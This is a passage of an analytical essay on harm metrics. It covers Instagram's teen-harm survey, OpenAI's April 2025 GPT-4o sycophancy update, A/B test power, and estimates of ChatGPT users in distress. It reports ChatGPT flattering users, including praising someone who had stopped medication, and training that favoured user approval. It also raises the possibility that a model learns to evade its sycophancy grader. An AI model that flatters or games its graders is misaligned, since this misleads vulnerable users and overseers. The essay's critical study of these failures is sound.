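The later figures are roughly half the initial ones, so it is reasonable to ask how the researchers cleaned and weighted the answers. The age data are also weak because the age question came last. Only 67.5% of respondents reached it, so the figures for young teenagers leave out everyone who quit earlier. Even so, 13% would be more than a minor problem unless the error were very large.

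Béjar told Zuckerberg that 51% of users had a negative experience on Instagram every week, a result that is more widely quoted but less useful. The exact figure was 51.6%, and it covers anyone who reported at least one of the five issues they were asked about, out of 22. Those 22 issues included seeing too many advertisements and having the app crash, so the total mixes sexual harassment with ordinary annoyance. It is also too low as a count of annoyances, because nobody answered questions about all 22.

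The survey included a holdout, a group of users whom Instagram had kept on a version of the app without its well-being team's recent changes. Few harm measures include such a group. The researchers also surveyed other users, so they could test whether the team's work had made any difference to people. They chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the changes reported seeing less disturbing violence and having less trouble posting, but more worries about data privacy. The researchers reported no other significant differences among the issues they compared.

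### Why the survey and the prevalence figures differ

From July to September 2021, bullying made up 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021). The survey's figure for young teenagers, 11%, is about 200 times as high. Both could be accurate, because Meta's figure is a share of views and the survey's is a share of the teenagers surveyed.

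| | Prevalence of bullying | BEEF survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts | Reviewers applying Meta's rules | The user |
| What it counts | Views | People |
| Time covered | A single view | Seven days |
| Private messages | Excluded | Included |
| Result for Instagram, 2021 | 0.05–0.06% of views | 11% of users aged 13 to 15 |

During Béjar's first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems that users reported did not break Facebook's rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. The same insult can be a joke between friends but cruel from a classmate, and a reviewer who sees only the post often cannot tell which. Meta acknowledges in *Bullying and Harassment* that its prevalence figure captures only bullying that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context.

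The choice between views and people matters even when everyone agrees on what counts. If a share *p* of views shows bullying and a person sees *n* posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one case is:

chance in a week = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a prevalence of 0.055%, a user who views 75 posts a day, or 525 a week, has a 25% chance of seeing at least one bullying post that week. In the survey, about one in four young teenagers reported seeing someone bully another person on Instagram in the past week. The prevalence Meta published could therefore produce the survey's figure if users were moderately active. The calculation assumes that bullying is spread evenly across feeds, but some users see a lot of it and others almost none, which would lower the share who see any.

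This arithmetic accounts for the number of people who witness bullying, but not the number who are bullied or receive unwanted sexual advances, because much of that happens in private. Of the users who had received unwanted advances, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages, and nearly 94% did not know the sender. Prevalence excludes private conversations, so Meta could cut it to zero for every kind of violation while most of these advances continued.

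Prevalence is the better guide to whether moderators are catching posts that break the rules, and moderators cannot use a survey to identify which posts to remove. The survey is much better for judging how many teenagers are being harassed. The choice of denominator also affects chatbot companies' estimates, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users were in mental distress.

### Meta's reply and the effect on decisions

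A Meta spokesman, quoted in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), said that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. Both points are correct, so the 13% is not an estimate for American teenagers, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as unwanted. Béjar defends the lack of a precise definition as deliberate. He told the senators that teenagers know when an advance is unwanted, whatever the message contains.

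According to The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill*, Meta also said that such surveys had led to new features, including warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment. These deal more with rude comments than with sexual messages from strangers. Béjar wrote that in September 2023 he still could not find a way for a minor to mark an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

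On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg, the chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri. By his account, Zuckerberg never replied, Sandberg expressed sympathy for his daughter, and Mosseri asked for a meeting. He says he also asked 20 or 30 people at the company, including Mosseri, to point out errors in his data, and that none did. This is only Béjar's account, and he is a critic of the company.

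He attributes the lack of action to Meta's reliance on numerical targets. Teams commit to changing a metric over six months, and those metrics determine how many people work on a problem. He told the senators that Instagram's well-being staff tried to set goals based on what teenagers experienced, but the company preferred to enforce its own rules. He had asked Mosseri what percentage of teenagers should be receiving unwanted advances. He argued that this figure is not a priority if no team has a goal for it.

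Béjar proposed that social media companies report each quarter the share of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances, for instance on their earnings calls with investors. This would put a harm measure beside revenue. It would also give Meta a reason to lower the number by changing the survey, for example by narrowing the question or moving it to where fewer unhappy users would see it. To prevent this, an outside body would need to set the wording and sampling in advance.

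### The 2026 settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several US territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The deal ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and committed Meta to adding child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Scripps News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026). The states had accused the company of designing addictive products for children. The settlement shows that a disputed harm can cost a company billions of dollars, but it does not establish that the accusation was true.

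Neither of Meta's two measures covered compulsive use. Prevalence tracks rule-breaking posts, and a feed with none can still be hard to put down. None of the 22 questions in the BEEF survey asked whether people spent longer on Instagram than they wanted to. The researchers planned to compare the answers with records of each user's sessions and time spent, but those records alone could not show whether users had wanted to spend less time.

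Meta had other evidence of the problem. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley read from the company's internal research, which reported that teenagers "often feel addicted" and unable to stop. Instagram already had the survey sample, the software and a holdout group, so it could have measured this regularly by adding a question about unwanted use to the survey and comparing the holdout group with everyone else.

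## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval against testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI chose a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, knowing that users liked it and came back to it more often. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Facebook's managers, by contrast, had figures for both objectionable content and app use when they found that demoting objectionable posts led people to open the app less often. Some of OpenAI's own testers thought the new model felt wrong, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

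Two accounts describe the decision. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May, a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

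### User approval as a training reward

Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct and safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

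The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users can rate only replies they have seen, so developers usually train a second model to predict how users would rate a new reply. OpenAI did not describe its method or publish the weight it gave each signal, but an example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal.

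| Reply | Quality score | Predicted approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid: the café will probably fail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattering: the café is a brilliant idea | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Once approval counts for more than a third of the total, training favours the flattering reply, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

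OpenAI believes that something similar happened to GPT-4o. It wrote that the April changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the failure concluded, more simply, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

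It was reasonable to use the clicks, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used them this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

### Four kinds of review

OpenAI put each update through four kinds of review before launch.

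| Review | What it involved | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Tests on fixed sets of prompts, without real users, covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Tests of whether the model would help malicious users, and of its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
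| A/B tests | A small number of users tried the model while OpenAI tracked their clicks, their preferences between paired replies and their usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI said that only its safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and those mostly concerned malicious users. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. Managers considered the other reviews and then used their judgement to decide whether to launch.

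None of the four included a specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this work part of the launch process. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and researchers had published sets of test questions that anyone could use.

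### Why HH won and what the testers objected to

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

The return rate had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used a product meant to show off research.

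HH's win in the A/B test was weaker evidence that it helped users than it looked. Training had rewarded the model for winning users' approval, and the test then measured approval again, through the same buttons and through side-by-side choices. It could show that the training had worked, but not whether the replies people liked had helped them. Return visits were a partly separate measure, but flattery can increase those too.

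The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had spent years making the chatbot warmer. The team thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and that it validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clearly sycophancy was identified before the release. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the newspaper's account places before the release. If that is right, the testers had named the problem, and managers had a more specific warning than vague unease. Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding in the launch review.

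OpenAI describes the launch decision as a choice between good test results and its experts' subjective doubts. It released the update because of the "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over its testers.

The decision was harder with the information available at the time than it now appears. Several figures were favourable, and a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would also stop many good updates. How much weight the testers deserved depends partly on how often they had objected to earlier updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI gave no figure for that. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days, without abandoning it, to measure what the testers had only sensed. It could have taken several hundred replies from HH and the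 existing model and asked reviewers to mark the flattering ones without knowing which model wrote them.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In a more serious case cited in the Georgetown Law brief, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

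Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. This was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The people in the A/B test had liked HH, but the update drew public complaints. These came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and it is not established that most people disliked the update. Opinions may also have changed with use. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may give a compliment a thumbs-up on the first day and be tired of compliments by the fourth, which an A/B test that compares single replies cannot detect.

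The rollback was only a partial remedy, because it gave hundreds of millions of people a model that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had criticised for a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI said that the restored version, which staff called GG, gave more balanced replies. But GG dated from late March, and Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company went back no further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

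OpenAI also knew little about how much harm either version did. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so this count is weak evidence of how much harm that update did.

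### Why an A/B test misses rare harm

Suppose OpenAI had included a harm measure in the A/B test. Whether the test could have detected a rise in harm depends on how many users took part. A standard approximation gives the number needed:

users per group ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the baseline rate, the share of users with the outcome under the old version, and *d* is the smallest change the company wants to detect. The formula assumes two groups of equal size whose members do not affect one another. It also assumes a 5% significance level, which means that a test of two identical versions would show a false difference one time in twenty. Finally, it assumes 80% power, which means that a test would detect a real change of size *d* four times in five. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

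The next table applies the formula to an invented return rate of 50% and a harm that affects 0.15% of users. OpenAI later found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in that share of its users.

| Change to be detected | Baseline | Change in percentage points | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate changes by 1% of its level | 50% | 0.5 | 160,000 |
| Harm rises by 10% of its level | 0.15% | 0.015 | About 1.07 million |
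| Harm rises by 26% of its level | 0.15% | 0.039 | 160,000 |

A test with 160,000 users per group can detect a tiny change in how many people return, but it can reliably detect only a large increase in harm. About 240 people in each group would be affected under the old version. A 10% rise would add 24 people in the group using the new version. Chance alone often produces a gap that size between two groups using the same version, so the test would detect the rise only about one time in five. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rise across all of them would affect another 75,000 people.

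Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the company can identify every affected user and that the harm appears before the test ends. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) acknowledged that bad replies in sensitive conversations were so rare, and the A/B tests so small, that the results had "wide error bars".

If a company used a strict guardrail metric, launching an update only when the data showed that harm had risen by less than 10%, a test with 160,000 users per group would be too small to clear most harmless updates. To avoid blocking them, the company would have to test on many more people, accept a looser limit or measure something more common than the harm itself.

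Sycophancy was probably common enough to measure. If 5% of users received a plainly sycophantic reply during a test, about 30,000 users per group would be enough to detect a 10% relative rise in that rate. Sycophantic replies are not the same as harm, but they could have served as a leading indicator of it, as high liquid levels could have at Texas City. The size of the A/B test therefore does not excuse the launch of HH.

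### The promise to block launches

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. It would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

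This promise would have covered HH, since testers had raised doubts about it even though the A/B test had looked good. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt had to be or whose doubt counted. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its internal thresholds for releasing a model or arranged for anyone outside to verify its corrections. It also asked who had authorised the April release. Measured against the six tests at the start, the promise included a consequence, but outsiders had no definition, named owner or audit by which to judge whether OpenAI kept it.

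OpenAI did begin to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report published that August on the company's tests of the new model, describes a score for how sycophantic a reply was, which OpenAI used as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts likely to elicit bad replies, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on random samples of replies, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with the GPT-5 model for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

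The two results support each other, and the second matters more because it comes from real conversations. But Goodhart's law applies here too, because OpenAI reported a lower sycophancy score after training the model to lower such a score. If the same kind of grader produced both scores, the model might have learned to avoid only what that grader detects, such as gushing praise, while still agreeing with users in subtler ways. Ratings by people who had no part in the training would be a useful check. The card also gives no limit above which OpenAI would have withheld the model.

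OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. The company kept GPT-4o available for another six months. It was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). A bad score alone was evidently not enough for OpenAI to remove a model that people liked.

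### The "Code Orange" memo

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo listing goals, one of which was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who learned this from four employees with access to the company's messages, did not report the other goals, so the memo may also have contained a safety target.

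OpenAI could reach its goal of 5% more daily users without flattery, through faster answers, new features or advertising. But Turley's message linked the shortfall to the safer model, which made a warmer personality an obvious way to improve the figure. The goal also had a number and a deadline, which the May promise lacked.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, defended the company's interest in return visits, saying it looks at whether people come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". This defense is partly right, since a chatbot that lectures its users may drive them away from good advice. HH is the clearest evidence against relying on the measure, because people returned more often to a version that OpenAI later judged to be a mistake. In the company's own research with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental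 and social outcomes on average, though this does not establish that heavy use was the cause.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, a few weeks after the memo. Edwards (2025) noted in *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities* that the company presented the model as warmer and more conversational, after complaints that earlier models had been too sycophantic and opposing complaints about how OpenAI had changed them.

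By then, OpenAI had added tests of mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch review. GPT-5.1 Instant, the everyday chat model, did worse on both than the early October version it replaced, though far better than the August version. Early data from real users suggested that it did slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but neither result had much statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating. There is no evidence that the Code Orange goal influenced this decision. The launch does show that a worse result on one of the new tests did not automatically stop a release.

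### Sycophancy as a launch criterion in 2026

ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced new default models. The announcement says the updated GPT-5.6 Sol offers "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but gives no figure for how often it does so. The accompanying system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but readers of the card cannot tell how the model scored or whether the score affected the launch.

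The card instead reports tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies, and OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that break its policies. This improves on single-prompt tests because some faults emerge only after many exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had included tests of the same kind in May.

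The next table shows the November 2025 and August 2026 launches. The percentages are failure rates on deliberately difficult test conversations, so they are much higher than the rates in ordinary use. The results of the two launches are not comparable because the 2025 tests judged only the final reply, while the 2026 tests judged every message.

| New model | Test | Failures, previous version | Failures, new version | Early result with real users |
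|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 5.6% | 11.7% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% | No increase observed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% | No increase observed |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, only the rise in failures on self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI launched the model because, or at least after, online experiments had shown no increase in bad replies, and it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. As with HH, a reassuring result from users outweighed a warning from another review, but the 2026 experiments checked for bad replies directly, whereas the HH test recorded only what people liked. How reassuring the result was depends on the size of the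 experiments, which OpenAI did not report alongside it. As the calculation above shows, a small test would probably miss a real increase.

OpenAI's more capable GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The results could block even OpenAI's own staff from using the model, so a test of behaviour can now delay a release. However, the alignment results in the card mainly concern whether the model obeys restrictions and is honest about its work. The system card for the next ChatGPT models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again covers mental health and deception.

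These tests cover the most dangerous situations in which a chatbot might tell people what they want to hear, but they might miss everyday ones. A model that praised every business plan and took the user's side in every quarrel could pass all the tests, because no single reply would break a policy.

In 2026 Anthropic measured this everyday kind of sycophancy by running a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, over conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company reported sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used its own program to assess its own model, but the figures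 are specific enough for a company to set a limit before a launch and to identify topics where the rate is much worse than the average.

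## ChatGPT: estimating how many users are in mental distress

In early 2025, OpenAI did not know how many ChatGPT users were suicidal or delusional, because its investigators searched conversations for fraud and other abuse but not for distress. It therefore had no baseline for telling whether more users were in crisis after the GPT-4o update that April. In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates, which were that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and about 0.15% showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide.

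OpenAI had reason to look for users in distress earlier. In 2020 its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and some distraught users said they needed these companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

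OpenAI could not realistically have counted such cases by reading conversations by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Software could have done some of the work. Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, analysed one user's long delusional exchange with ChatGPT. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, it is unclear whether OpenAI was running safety classifiers on conversations at the time, but they would probably have flagged this one.

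### How OpenAI built the estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company estimates the number of users in mental distress. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies. They cover severe symptoms such as psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and mania; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, in which someone seems attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions.

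After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a team under Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of real conversations and used an automated system to flag the worrying ones. The next table gives the estimates. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* calculated the numbers of people and messages from OpenAI's totals of about 800 million users and 18 billion messages a week.

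| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The share of users with any suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%. Gizmodo added the three groups together and got nearly three million people, but that is an upper limit because some users fall into more than one group. All of these figures are weekly, so the share of users affected over a year must be higher unless the same people show the signs every week.

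### How well ChatGPT replied

OpenAI had three other measures, which covered ChatGPT's replies rather than its users.

One was an estimate of how often replies in real conversations fell short of the taxonomies. Another was a set of offline evaluations containing more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations on each subject. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded these, and the new tests were built around cases that earlier models handled badly. Finally, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from different models. The table compares the version of GPT-5 released on 3 October with the 15 August version, except in the last column, which compares it with GPT-4o.

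| Subject | Good replies on the hard tests, August and October | Fall in bad replies, hard tests | Fall in bad replies, real conversations | Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27%, then 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, then 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, then 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

The 27% is the share of test conversations about psychosis or mania that GPT-5 handled well, and OpenAI had chosen those tests because they were likely to draw out bad replies. heise online's *ChatGPT* wrongly presented it as a share of real conversations. For real conversations, OpenAI published only the relative fall in bad replies. A fall of 65% could mean that bad replies went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With 9 million messages a week showing signs of suicidal thoughts, the final rates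 would mean 315,000 or about 31,500 bad replies a week.

The clinicians saw much less improvement than the automated graders, even though the clinicians were comparing GPT-5 with an older model. Part of the gap probably comes from how OpenAI built the tests. If engineers collect cases that one model fails, almost any later model will look better on them. OpenAI also used the same standard to train the model and to grade it, as it did with its sycophancy score.

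The clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same conclusion about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not report the share of replies they called undesirable, which is needed to judge how good that agreement is. Two clinicians who each rejected half of all replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If each rejected a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance. OpenAI described the reliability as only "fair".

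Some of this disagreement is about medicine rather than measurement. Platformer notes that there is little consensus on what a chatbot should do when someone is in crisis, and a user can easily ignore a hotline number. So a score of 92% means that a grading model rated 92% of replies as consistent with OpenAI's policy, not that a psychiatrist would approve of 92% of them.

### The base-rate problem

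Rare conditions are hard to count with an imperfect classifier because false positives can outnumber real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company did not publish either of the two error rates readers would need to judge its estimates, so the rates below are invented.

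Suppose that 0.07% of users actually show signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier flags 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users (its false-alarm rate). Among a million users, the results would be as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| All users | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

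The classifier flags about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true rate, and 39% of its flags are correct. If engineers halved the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, it would flag about 0.11% of users, and 56% of the flags would be correct. A company that published the flagged share each quarter would then report a drop of nearly a third, even though its users were just as distressed as before.

A simple formula can correct for this. The flagged share is made up of real cases and false alarms:

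flagged share = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging it gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.163% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives the true share, 0.07%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for medical screening. It works only if both error rates are accurate, and for a rare condition it is extremely sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The next table keeps the flagged share at 0.163% and changes only the assumed error rates.

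| Recall | False-alarm rate | True rate | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.070% | 560,000 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.126% | 1 million |
| 90% | 0.15% | 0.014% | 115,000 |
| 60% | 0.10% | 0.105% | 840,000 |

The estimate ranges from about 115,000 people to a million if the false-alarm rate shifts by 0.05 percentage points in either direction. Recall has a smaller but still large effect.

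In practice a company would not need to measure the false-alarm rate directly. It could ask clinicians to check a random sample of flagged users, which gives the precision (39% in the example), and then use an equivalent formula:

true rate = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Checking a thousand flagged users would be enough to estimate precision to within about three percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because reviewers have to find the cases the classifier missed. In the example, these are 70 people among 998,371, or about one in 14,000, so checking 100,000 unflagged users would find only about seven. Meta's approach to rare violations would help. OpenAI could sample more heavily from conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, then correct for the uneven sampling. Checking conversations still wouldn't identify users in crisis who ask ChatGPT only about their homework.

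OpenAI did not state whether its 0.07% figure was a raw share of flags or a corrected estimate. If it was raw, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would account for most of the flags, and if the classifier caught 90% of real cases, the true rate would be about 0.02%. If the classifier instead missed most real cases and rarely raised false alarms, the true rate would be well above 0.07%. The figure is best treated as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, but it shows that the problem involves far more people than the few dozen whose cases journalists had found.

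### Why distress is not the same as harm

Someone who tells ChatGPT that they want to die may have felt that way long before they opened it. According to figures that Platformer cites from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Any product with 800 million weekly users will have many users in distress, whether it helps them, harms them or has no effect.

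The share of users in distress could rise if ChatGPT became better at supporting people, because more of them might confide in it. The share could also fall if ChatGPT became cold and unhelpful, because some of them would leave without being any better off. OpenAI's estimates therefore don't measure harm, but they are useful for showing how many people depend on ChatGPT replying well.

These estimates may also understate how many people are at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, by some estimates 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation. Most of them would show no sign of psychosis in a given week.

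To distinguish users' distress from harm caused by ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to compare users with similar people who had a different experience of the product. Comparing users with non-users would not be enough, because people who are already struggling may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from RAND, a US research organisation, showing that as many as 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, rising to 22% of those aged 18 to 21. These are also the peak years for a first episode of psychosis, so chatbot use and psychosis would often coincide even if chatbots had no effect.

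A better comparison would use random assignment. When OpenAI introduces a change whose effect on vulnerable users is uncertain, such as a longer memory, it could give the change to a random half of willing users several months before the rest. It would ask both groups the same questions about their symptoms at the start and end of that period. Like any A/B test, this would not show what would have happened without ChatGPT, and it would need a very large sample to detect an effect on something as rare as psychosis.

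Medical records offer different evidence, because a clinician who knows the patient can judge the chatbot's role. In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. That is also about 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence, because the Danish figure is a share of people already in psychiatric care and covers only cases that staff happened to write down. The researchers expect there are many more cases and stress that their study does not establish cause.

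*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a study of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, shows why such sorting matters. It identified 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. A keyword search alone would have counted them all, but three raters read the notes and decided that only 28 had "AI psychosis", in which conversations with a chatbot had contributed to the illness. Another 17 had used a chatbot without apparent effect. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes showed no sign that they had ever talked to a chatbot.

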